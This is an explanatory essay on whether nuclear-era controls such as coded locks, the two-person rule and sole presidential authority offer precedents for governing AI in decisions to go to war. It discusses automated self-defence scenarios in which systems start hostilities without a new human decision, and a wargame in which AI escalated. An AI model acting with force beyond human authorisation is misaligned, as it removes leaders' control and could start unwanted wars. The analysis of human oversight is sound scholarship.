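# Do Past Rules for Complex Military Technologies Apply to AI in Decisions to Use Force?

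## What part can AI play in a decision to use force?

Scholars of international relations call a government's decision to start or join a war a decision on the resort to force. Heads of state and government, cabinets and sometimes parliaments make it, relying on advice from diplomats, military staffs and intelligence services. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now help prepare that advice by sorting satellite images and intercepted messages, estimating what an adversary is about to do and comparing courses of action. In some defence systems, it could also respond to an attack before any official knew of it. States have dealt with machines and warnings in decisions this serious before, above all with nuclear weapons, but some scholars doubt that the lessons apply to AI.

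### Going to war and fighting one

Different law applies to the resort to force and to the conduct of war. Once fighting has begun, international humanitarian law governs whom soldiers may target, how much harm to civilians they may risk and how they must treat prisoners. Writers in the just war tradition call this *jus in bello*. Whether a state may fight at all is a question of *jus ad bellum*, and the main source of law on it is the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter makes two exceptions. Article 42 allows the Security Council to take military action to maintain or restore international peace, which in practice means that it authorises states to act. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself, or help another to do so, if an armed attack occurs,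 until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace.

A state claiming self-defence must therefore establish that an attack has happened and who launched it. Some governments also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, and for them a prediction may be enough. States already rely on sensors and analysts for such judgements, and increasingly on software. A state that gets these judgements wrong may be the first to attack.

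Most public debate about military AI is about its use in fighting wars, in weapons that select their own targets or programs that propose targets to an officer. In *Computer says, “war”?*, the political scientists Toni Erskine and Steven Miller (2026) ask what happens when AI is used in the earlier decision about whether to use force. They consider existing systems, not future machines with superhuman intelligence.

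### Two routes into the decision

Erskine and Miller describe two ways in which AI could enter a decision to use force. One is automated self-defence, in which a system detects an attack and responds, with force or a cyber operation, without a new human decision. For example, a government's network-defence software might find malicious code spreading through the national power grid at three in the morning, trace it to a neighbour's military servers and disable them within seconds. If the neighbour's air-defence radars depended on those servers, its generals would wake up unable to detect incoming aircraft and believing they were under attack. No minister would have made a decision that night, but somebody would have decided, perhaps months before, to switch the system on and set its limits.

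Armed drones, in the air or under water, could produce the same result. Erskine and Miller cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who has constructed scenarios in which an autonomous system starts a war by mistake. In one, an underwater vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a signal, and the encounter escalates. Deeks asks how much care a state must have taken beforehand to escape responsibility under international law for such an error.

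The other route is the decision-support system, software that gives human decision makers assessments, predictions or recommendations and leaves the choice to them. In *Technology and tactics* (2026), Assaad and Williams, two engineers at the Australian National University, describe an imaginary one. One group of models monitors sensor networks for departures from peacetime patterns, such as missile launches or unusual traffic on strategic routes. Another searches intelligence reports, news and transcripts for anything unusual. A leader receives the resulting threat analysis, and a third group of models combines it with maps and data on military resources and the adversary's movements to suggest a strategy. The leader also has human advisers and can ignore the software.

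The weak point in this example is the training data. Assaad and Williams suppose that the models learned the adversary's movements from civilian data gathered in peacetime. An adversary preparing for war behaves differently, so the forecast could fail in the crisis the leader wanted it for. Nobody could test the system properly in advance either, because the conditions of a real decision to go to war exist only when a leader faces one.

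In the collection that Erskine and Miller introduce, the philosopher Karina Vold suggests that AI decision-support systems could help commanders narrow down and rank their options, and could offset human weaknesses such as fatigue. A comparison with AI has to start from how governments actually decide, including when a cabinet is tired at the end of a long crisis.

### Terms from the nuclear world

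Much of the vocabulary for both routes comes from nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the people, procedures, sensors and links that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to use or withhold nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US lieutenant general Jack Shanahan (2025) counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the US Air Force alone. He follows US doctrine in separating NC3, the means, from nuclear command and control, which is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. That doctrine lists five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after the decision. Software used in planning or monitoring can influence the decision without being part of the deciding function.

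Engineers and officers want such an arrangement to provide both positive and negative control. Positive control ensures that forces carry out an authorised order, so it fails if a submarine never receives a valid order to fire. Negative control ensures that forces do not act without an authorised order, so it fails if the submarine's crew fires without one. The two aims can conflict, since an extra lock that prevents an unauthorised launch may also delay an authorised one. Automated self-defence raises the same problem outside the nuclear field, because it makes a response more certain by removing the person who might have withheld it.

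A human is *in the loop* when no action follows unless a person starts it. This is stricter than having a human *on the loop*, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Several nuclear powers have pledged to keep human control over nuclear use. But a president who approves whatever appears on the screen is still in the loop, so how much protection this gives depends on what the person does there. The difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and stress is extreme.

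Erskine and Miller add that there may be several loops. The US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, some of them rivals, and each could build its own AI tools. A leader might then face competing machine assessments, or a single assessment that blends them in ways that are hard to separate.

### Evidence of present use

Nobody has shown publicly that a leader used AI to decide whether to go to war. In January 2026, Assaad and Williams knew of no AI decision-support system used for that purpose, except indirectly, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. Two years earlier, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller called AI's existing influence limited and indirect. They maintain that view in their 2026 article, which also cites reports of tests that come closer to the decision. The consultancy Rhombus Power has tried to predict military aggression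 by adversaries, and contractors working with US special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but he thought AI would almost certainly be introduced into neighbouring systems.

Erskine and Miller go further and call direct use "imminent and inevitable". They give three reasons: AI already informs decisions in courts, hospitals and cockpits; states feel they must match their adversaries; and American technology companies, which used to avoid military work, now sell their models for it. In late 2024, for example, the AI company Anthropic joined the data firm Palantir in offering its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. In the same article they admit that the proposal "remains speculative", which seems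 the fairer description. Their reasons show that AI is available and that states feel pressure to use it, but leave open whether a head of government would want it for this particular decision.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, a month after the article appeared. That war has produced far more evidence about military AI, nearly all of it about the conduct of war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said on the record in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also records his assurance that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

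A second official source is a sworn court filing quoted in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. In it, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed xAI's Grok among four models able to support national security work. The filing also refers to 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The quoted passages do not establish the article's conclusion that the administration relied on Grok to direct thousands of strikes.

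Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* (Bloomberg, June) that Central Command uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Claude and other AI tools, to generate "points of interest" and help personnel make decisions. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* explains that Maven recommends strike options, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a person then gives the order or asks for further approval. Staffs planning strikes therefore already use the kind of decision support that Erskine and Miller describe, though at a lower level than the one that concerns Erskine and Miller. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supplies Claude, told Bloomberg that his company does not know exactly how the military used its models.

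Two unconfirmed press reports bear more directly on the decision to use force. Thubron's *AI-driven warfare is here* relays reports that Claude assisted with intelligence analysis and scenario planning for the opening strikes on Iran. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* repeats a Washington Post claim that the same model played a part in the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Planning for an opening strike comes before the war, and a leader weighing an attack will want to know what it would achieve. If software helped staff answer that question, it had some influence on the decision. Neither report describes anyone asking a model whether the United States should attack.

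Other claims are accusations or await an official finding. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in late November that the United States and Israel had used AI as an instrument of aggression. His charge concerns the purpose of the wars, and the remarks quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) contain no evidence about how either government reached its decision. It is also unclear whether AI played a role in the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war. In March, Chatham House found no confirmation that it had. By November, O'Connor cited media accounts that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had still not released its inquiry's findings.

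O'Connor's article suggests a form of influence that neither route quite covers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told him that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. In Feldstein's account, targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. A government might then go to war without any advice from a machine, because it expects its machines to win. Feldstein is judging the leaders' state of mind from the outside, and testing his judgement would require the records of their deliberations.

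Those records are secret, so the lack of public reports of direct use is only limited evidence that it hasn't happened. Intelligence summaries also need not identify which findings came from a language model. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning, because its output can otherwise enter the process without attribution.

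### Would leaders listen?

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fears about AI's part in decisions to use force are misplaced. It argues that political leaders, who rarely lack self-confidence, would neither hand the nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. A democratic leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would face public outrage, and an authoritarian one is even less willing to share power. The commentary also points to technical obstacles, since an enemy could manipulate the inputs and there are no data on nuclear wars from which a model could learn. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In the case of Iran, it finds no link between the decision to go to war and the fears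 about AI that have drawn so much research money.

This argument is a strong answer to the concern that leaders will delegate a nuclear launch outright to AI, and Erskine and Miller also find little appetite for that anywhere. It is a weaker answer to the concern that AI will influence leaders' decisions. A leader can overrule a machine's advice only if he knows he is receiving it, and Assaad and Williams are concerned with effects that are hard to trace, not with a president declaring war because a machine told him to. The commentary itself gives an example of such influence, warning that AI-generated images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

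A leader's self-confidence also does not settle the question of automated self-defence outside the nuclear field. Leaders may switch on a cyber defence or a drone patrol without feeling that they are giving up a decision for war, although they may turn out to have done so. They usually do it for speed. By the commentary's estimate, leaders traditionally had some 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response, and hypersonic weapons cut that to less than ten. The author fears that people will decide badly in so short a time. A government with the same fear could take it as a reason to automate conventional and cyber defence, where the law and public feeling are weaker obstacles.

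## Why is the precedent said to be missing?

Osonde Osoba, a researcher who has worked at LinkedIn and at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, writes in *AI Governance for Military Decision Making* (2026) that governing the complexity AI brings to military decision making is urgent but "lacks clear precedents". A precedent here means an earlier arrangement that worked under conditions similar enough to those of the new case for its lessons to apply. Many earlier arrangements resemble military AI in some respect, but people disagree about whether any resembles it closely enough.

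### Osoba's reasons

Osoba's abstract doesn't give an explicit reason for the claim, but it suggests one, as does a policy brief he wrote for the same research project. Erskine (2025) published that brief with others from the project in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. How the steps below fit together is an inference from these summaries.

Osoba expects rivalry and growing security needs to push armed forces to adopt more AI, which will add complexity. He describes the military decision-making institutions that must absorb it as complex adaptive systems. Such a system has many parts that keep adjusting to one another, as traders do in a market, and studying the parts separately won't reveal how the whole will behave. In his view, AI is now a massive shock to these institutions.

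If he is right, the rules have to govern an organisation of people and software that is still changing. Suppose a defence ministry gives its analysts a program that summarises intercepted messages. The analysts learn to phrase their questions to suit it. After the program has performed well for a year, their managers cut the time for checking its summaries, a change that Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn about in another of the briefs. New recruits never learn to do the work by hand. Nobody has altered the software, but the rules written when it was installed now apply to a different organisation.

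Osoba also argues that technical explanations of an algorithm will not settle who is accountable for its use. Engineers might reconstruct every step behind a threat estimate without establishing whether the minister, the analyst or the supplier should answer for acting on it. If so, inspecting the algorithm, an obvious practice to borrow from other fields, would solve only part of the problem.

He still uses analogies himself. He compares military institutions with other complex decision systems to help explain problems such as the loss of human skills, and he adapts his proposed governance standard from private companies. So when he says there is no "clear" precedent, he seems to mean that no ready-made model exists, though there could still be a good deal to learn from other cases.

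Other writers put more weight on existing governance. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, point out that armed forces and governments have long had ways to govern how they develop, buy and use advanced weapons, ranging from rules with legal force to softer guidance. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the legal guardrails for AI decision support are a work in progress, but they must rest on well-developed laws, policies and traditions.

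Both points are compatible with Osoba's. A procurement review can keep a faulty radar out of service, but it was never meant to check whether a cabinet relied too heavily on the software that prepared its briefing.

### A familiar problem that still needs new methods

Assaad and Williams approach the question as engineers and take a middle position. They see a parallel between today's debate and an earlier one about missile defence software, particularly over how much time leaders would have to weigh the evidence of a threat. But they conclude that AI does need new approaches.

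Assaad and Williams give two main reasons. The systems are becoming more capable, and people now create, use and repurpose them throughout civilian life and defence. Software written for a particular missile defence system has a known purpose, but a shipping company's vessel-tracking model might, with some retraining, end up contributing to a military threat assessment. The officer who reads the assessment may not know this. They ask how anyone can prevent bad outcomes from a system whose components are hard even to identify.

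In their recommendations, however, they do look to past technologies. They suggest that states might create an independent regulator to make sure that safety reviews happen, and that the control of other high-hazard technologies may offer "useful inspiration", giving nuclear technology as the example. Williams trained as a nuclear physicist. The article doesn't specify which kind of nuclear control the two have in mind, but an independent regulator and safety reviews seem closer to reactor licensing than to missile limits.

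Assaad and Williams borrow only an institution from the nuclear field and don't claim that AI behaves like a reactor. Their position is closer to Osoba's than it first appears, because both expect to reuse parts of older arrangements rather than find a whole one that fits.

### How history helps and misleads

Two books on American foreign policy explain how to make such comparisons and why officials often make them badly. At Harvard, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advise decision makers to list how the present resembles and differs from a past case before drawing a lesson from it, and to separate what they know from what is unclear and what they merely presume.

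One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, health officials thought of the influenza of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people worldwide. President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and tens of millions of Americans were vaccinated. No epidemic came, and the government halted the programme after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

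A list of differences could have shown how little anyone knew and made it easier to prepare the vaccine while holding back the injections, though it would not have proved the virus harmless. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds. Neustadt and May recommend his question to anyone about to act on a presumption.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) is about the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Khong shows that policymakers use analogies to help define their situation, judge what is at stake and find a response, as well as for illustration. They also use them to estimate whether the response will work, whether it is morally right and what might go wrong.

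Officials who compared Vietnam to Korea saw the kind of communist aggression that the United States had already resisted successfully. The comparison also made them cautious, because China had entered the Korean War as American troops approached its border. Khong argues that the analogy helps explain why President Lyndon Johnson intervened but chose gradual escalation over harsher options. George Ball, a senior State Department official, made a more careful comparison but lost the argument. He objected that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and he thought France's defeat in Vietnam was the better guide.

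Khong uses psychology to explain such failures. People tend to choose an analogy because it superficially resembles the present and then keep it even when evidence contradicts it.

Writers on AI and war also reason from famous cases. Assaad and Williams use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to warn against trusting an interpretation too readily. In one of the briefs that Erskine published, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes describe thought experiments on the same crisis. They suggest that AI might help leaders recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. We cannot tell from the crisis which effect would be stronger, because nobody in 1962 had such a system.

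Machine learning complicates the matter further because, as Erskine and Davis observe, the models use old data to interpret the present and predict the future. A leader who consults one is therefore relying on a comparison with earlier cases, usually without seeing a list of how those cases differ from the current one.

### "AI is like nuclear weapons"

In 2023 Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, called the race to develop military AI "our Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Erskine and Miller read this as claiming that the stakes permit, or even require, conduct that people would otherwise think wrong. They contrast it with the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, writing as members of a species whose survival was in doubt, appealed to governments.

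People have thus used the same weapon to argue both for racing and for restraint. AI companies also have commercial reasons to prefer the argument for racing. While lobbying for the right to train its models on copyrighted material, OpenAI warned that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American ones did not.

For AI that advises leaders on the resort to force, Neustadt and May's two lists might look like this:

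| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Rivals speak of a race and fear coming second. | States own nuclear weapons. Private companies build many of the leading AI models and also sell them to civilians. |
| A mistake could help to start a war that nobody wanted. | A nuclear weapon does the damage itself. Advice does damage only if people act on it. |
| Nobody can rehearse the real event. | The physics of a warhead is the same in peace and war. An adversary's behaviour, which the software has to predict, is not. |
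| Governments keep the details secret. | Inspectors can count missiles and track uranium. People can copy software without leaving much for an inspector to find. |
| Leaders may have very little time. | A warhead design can stay in service for decades. A developer may replace a model within months. |

The similarities between AI and earlier military technologies are good reasons to worry, but they mostly concern danger and rivalry, while the differences mostly concern what a rule would have to control. A treaty that limits the number of launchers works because launchers are large, scarce and held by governments. Software that advises a president has none of these properties. Someone who considered only the similarities might conclude that AI needs a treaty like those for missiles.

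The lists would change for automated self-defence, because a system that disables a foreign server or fires on a ship does the damage itself, which makes it more like a weapon. They would also change if the comparison were with another part of nuclear history, such as the computers that warned of attack or the procedures for authorising a launch, so "nuclear weapons" is too broad a category to treat as one precedent.

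Another problem with the comparison is that AI and nuclear weapons are no longer separate. Erskine and Miller explain that constant surveillance combined with rapid analysis could expose mobile missiles, and that better ocean sensors could expose submarines. They think such massive vulnerability is unlikely for the foreseeable future. But a government that is merely unsure whether its deterrent would survive may feel pressure to use it early in a crisis, so AI could influence a nuclear decision without advising anyone.

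### Six questions to ask of a precedent

The differences in the table and the disagreements between these scholars suggest six questions to ask about each earlier arrangement. These questions were devised for the comparisons that follow, and no scholar or government has adopted them as a standard.

1. Does the precedent govern an act or a judgement?
2. Can outsiders observe compliance?
3. Can anyone test the system in realistic conditions?
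4. Who owns it?
5. How fast does it change?
6. Do rivals share an interest in restraint?

A rule can forbid the act of launching a missile until the right person gives the order. Rules can also affect how people judge whether the marks on a radar screen are missiles, for instance by fixing who must see the evidence and who may object, but they cannot guarantee that the judgement is right. Automated self-defence involves both act and judgement, because the system's interpretation of events leads directly to the response. A decision-support system is involved almost entirely in judgement. Erskine and Miller think this is one reason regulators overlook such systems, since regulators associate harm with the use of weapons and not with the earlier reasoning.

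Governments discuss war in secret and dislike outside limits on how they deliberate, which makes compliance hard to observe. A domestic overseer with a security clearance may see a great deal, even when a foreign government sees nothing. Sarah Logan, an Australian scholar of intelligence, notes in her brief that Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has already reported on how the country's agencies use AI. An arrangement that relies on a national inspector could therefore work where one that relies on states checking each other may fail.

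Testing can also give partial answers, even though nobody can stage a real decision to go to war. Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 RAND wargaming study, co-written by Osoba, in which AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals of deterrence, making escalation more likely. A wargame can reveal such a weakness, but its players know that nobody will die. In his brief, Neil Renic, a scholar of military ethics, suggests a narrower use of simulation, in which researchers would shorten the time allowed for a decision step by step and watch for the point at which people stop exercising real control.

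Ownership matters because a rule has to bind whoever can change the system. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, distinguish the developers who build an AI tool from the integrators who fit it into an organisation and the users who rely on it. Integrators have to understand both sides, but organisations often overlook them. Each group may work for a different employer. Logan warns that intelligence agencies cannot easily examine the data behind models they buy, so even a government willing to follow a strict rule may be unable to. It also cannot rely on suppliers' promises. In February 2025, Google removed its commitment not to design AI for weapons, seven years after making it.

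A single approval is poorly suited to a technology that changes rapidly. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* (2024) describes a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which addressing a technology's full risks becomes a priority only after society depends on it too heavily to change course. Assaad and Williams propose that safety reviewers specify in advance which events in a system's life would require a new assessment. A precedent that provides for repeated review is therefore more useful here than one built around a single inspection.

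The record on restraint is mixed. States resist limits that might put them at a disadvantage, and Persi Paoli and Afina note that states harmonise their internal rules on military technology only as far as this brings military advantage, for example within an alliance. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has still found some encouragement in the history of nuclear arms control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control. They probably gave up little by agreeing, since few governments seem to want AI to make such decisions.

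Restraint in using AI for decision support could put a state at a greater disadvantage. Osoba imagines a state whose procedures for responsible AI slow its response to a threat and weaken its ability to deter an attack. A government that took this possibility seriously would want its rivals to accept the same delay, and a way to verify that they had.

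## How was nuclear use kept under human authority?

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of governments trying to keep fast, dangerous systems under their leaders' orders. American officers and engineers call this the "always/never" problem, because a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), political scientist Peter Feaver's history of civilian control over the US arsenal, shows how hard it was to achieve both. The "always" requirement is called positive control and the "never" requirement negative control, and the two often conflict. A bomb stored in pieces in a guarded depot is very unlikely to explode by mistake, but an enemy may destroy the depot before anyone can assemble the bomb.

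Feaver calls control assertive when civilian leaders deny soldiers the means of using nuclear weapons, and delegative when commanders could use the weapons on their own but leaders trust them not to. The United States began with assertive control. In 1946 Congress gave the bombs to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1948 President Harry Truman refused to transfer them to the armed forces. Crews could also keep an early bomb's nuclear core separate from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use.

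Then the Soviet Union acquired forces that could strike with little warning. By the end of the 1950s the US armed forces held most of the stockpile, and newer weapons had their nuclear cores sealed inside. Officials now needed safeguards for weapons that were ready to fire.

### From the president's order to the launch

Public accounts of an American launch order come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and from Bruce Blair, who served in an underground missile control centre in the 1970s and later became a scholar of nuclear command. Some details are secret, but the main steps are well known.

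1. The president confers with advisers. A military aide stays nearby with a briefcase, nicknamed the football, that contains a summary of the attack options. Over a secure line, the president speaks to officers in the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon and to whichever advisers the staff can reach. If the president is considering launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands, they may have only a few minutes.
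2. The president chooses an option.
3. The president proves his or her identity. An officer in the command centre reads out a challenge code, and the president answers with the matching code from a card nicknamed the biscuit.
4. The command centre sends the order. Its encrypted message, which Blair put at about 150 characters, identifies the war plan and the launch time and includes codes that the crews need.
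5. The crews authenticate the message by comparing its codes with sealed ones that they keep in a safe.
6. The crews launch. In a control centre for land-based missiles, two officers turn their keys together, and normally a second pair in another centre must do the same. On a submarine, the message supplies the combination to a safe that holds a firing key.

Blair estimated that land-based missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. From the third step on, everyone is checking whether the order is genuine, and nobody has the job of judging whether the president was right to give it.

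### The two-person rule and the coded lock

Under the two-person rule, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that launches it. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the missile control centres, the key switches were too far apart for one officer to turn both. The rule relies on two people being unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time.

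Guards and rules looked weaker in Europe, where the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its allies' forces. In late 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) bases and found American bombs already mounted on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. The law required the United States to keep custody of the bombs, but on one runway that meant a single American sentry with a rifle. The committee pressed for a physical barrier, and engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, could offer a coded lock.

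On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks in National Security Action Memorandum 160, which covered nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American units held. The lock, called a permissive action link, interrupts the arming of the warhead until someone enters the right code, which a higher headquarters keeps and releases only with an authorised order. Soldiers can therefore guard, move and even steal a weapon without being able to use it. Later versions had longer codes and disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts.

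Feaver describes considerable military resistance to the locks. Officers feared that in war the code to unlock a weapon might arrive late or never, and some took the locks as a sign of distrust. The Navy argued that a submarine needed to be able to retaliate even if it lost contact with its commanders. American missile submarines did not get a comparable coded control until 1997. As far as the public knows, Britain never fitted such locks to its missile submarines.

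According to Blair, the Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch, and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code. Blair had worked with the system himself, but the disagreement is still unresolved. If he was right, the locks that civilian leaders believed were a safeguard were of little use for years.

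No unauthorised nuclear launch is publicly known. This is encouraging, but it can't be due entirely to the safeguards, because many weapons had no coded lock for much of the nuclear era.

### Authority given in advance

Nuclear planners also had to decide what would happen if an attack killed the president or cut communications. President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this in 1957 by authorising senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. The commanders received detailed instructions over the next few years, and the government declassified those instructions decades later.

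The instructions applied when there was no time to get a decision from the president. They permitted retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and, in some circumstances, the use of nuclear weapons to defend major American forces abroad. Commanders were to contact the president as soon as they could, and the instructions warned them not to assume this authority because of an accident or misinformation.

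The warning did not reassure McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. In January 1961 he told the new president that a commander who faced substantial Soviet military action and couldn't reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy still left the arrangement in place.

During the 1964 election campaign, President Lyndon Johnson told an audience in Seattle that only the president controlled American nuclear weapons. His opponent, Barry Goldwater, had suggested giving NATO's commander some discretion over smaller nuclear weapons. Declassified papers show that Johnson had approved an updated version of Eisenhower's advance instructions that year. Voters and foreign governments could not have learned this from his speech.

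In 1968, President Johnson's advisers found that the standing plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the original attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson approved a more limited version. It isn't clear from the public record whether or when later presidents withdrew all advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In Britain, each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

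Advance delegation is quite similar to automated self-defence. In both, a leader decides beforehand when force may be used without a new decision, and has to describe a future crisis in general terms. But a commander could judge that the president had never meant the instructions for the situation at hand, while an automated system would apply its conditions as written or as it had learned them.

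### What happened on the submarine B-59

The best-known story of an officer preventing a nuclear launch comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were tracking a Soviet submarine, B-59, which carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. They dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but Soviet submariners later said the explanation never reached them. B-59's crew was suffering from heat and foul air and had lost contact with Moscow.

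Vadim Orlov, who led a radio interception team on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after consulting Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and then surfaced the submarine.

There is little evidence for the popular accounts of a vote in which Arkhipov alone refused to start a nuclear war. Orlov described a conversation, not a formal veto, and other submariners on the mission have questioned his story. In 1997, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the submarine surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft fired near it and a startled captain might have dived and mistaken the shots for an attack. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya has collected the submariners' recollections, which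 also differ on what their superiors told them before they sailed about using the torpedo. The recollections agree more on the conditions aboard than on how close B-59 came to firing.

Still, by most accounts the torpedo had no lock that needed a code from Moscow, so much depended on the officers' restraint. A coded lock could have prevented them from firing it, but they still would not have known what the explosions around them meant.

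### Why one person decides

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. It began as a way to restrain the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General George Marshall noted that the next bomb was not to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948, a National Security Council policy left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president. Supporters also argue that sole authority lets the president decide before incoming missiles land.

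Advisers may object, but no rule requires the secretary of defense or Congress to agree to a president's order to use nuclear weapons. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. The authentication procedure could confirm only that the order came from the president, not that the president was sane.

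Officers must refuse an illegal order, as General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators at a 2017 hearing. When they asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he did not know. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war, but Congress has never passed it.

Sole authority makes it easy to identify who is responsible for an order. It also means that one person acting on a mistaken belief could issue a valid order.

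### New pledges of human control

Governments have responded to AI by promising that people will remain in charge of nuclear use. They have made the promise in several forms:

| Date | Who made it | What people are to control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Political pledge |
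| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | The actions that carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in national law |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI | Resolution, not legally binding |

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their 2022 pledge at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shanahan points out that the document doesn't mention AI. But it includes actions that inform a decision, so it covers the intelligence and warning that reach a leader as well as the launch. Erskine and Miller quote US nuclear planning guidance from 2024, which repeats this wording and commits the US to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases". The Blueprint for Action, which 61 states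 supported at a conference in Seoul in September 2024, uses similar language.

The statement that Biden and Xi made two months later refers only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. On a literal reading, either country could let AI prepare all the evidence for that decision and still keep its promise.

The 2022 wording had already proved hard to extend. According to Shanahan, a draft of the US-led political declaration on military AI recommended the same human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions. The final 2023 version does not mention nuclear weapons.

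Congress's policy, set out in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, is that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the authentication of orders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Members of both parties had proposed a stricter bill in 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not enact it.

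The most detailed international text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this principle into practice and rule out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble mentions distorted information, shorter response times, hacking and automation bias, so the concern was clearly broader than a computer launching nuclear weapons by itself.

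The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. France, Britain, China and the United States had all promised some form of human control, and the resolution's preamble notes their statements, but they would not endorse a text that applied the principle to the whole system and asked them to explain how they implemented it.

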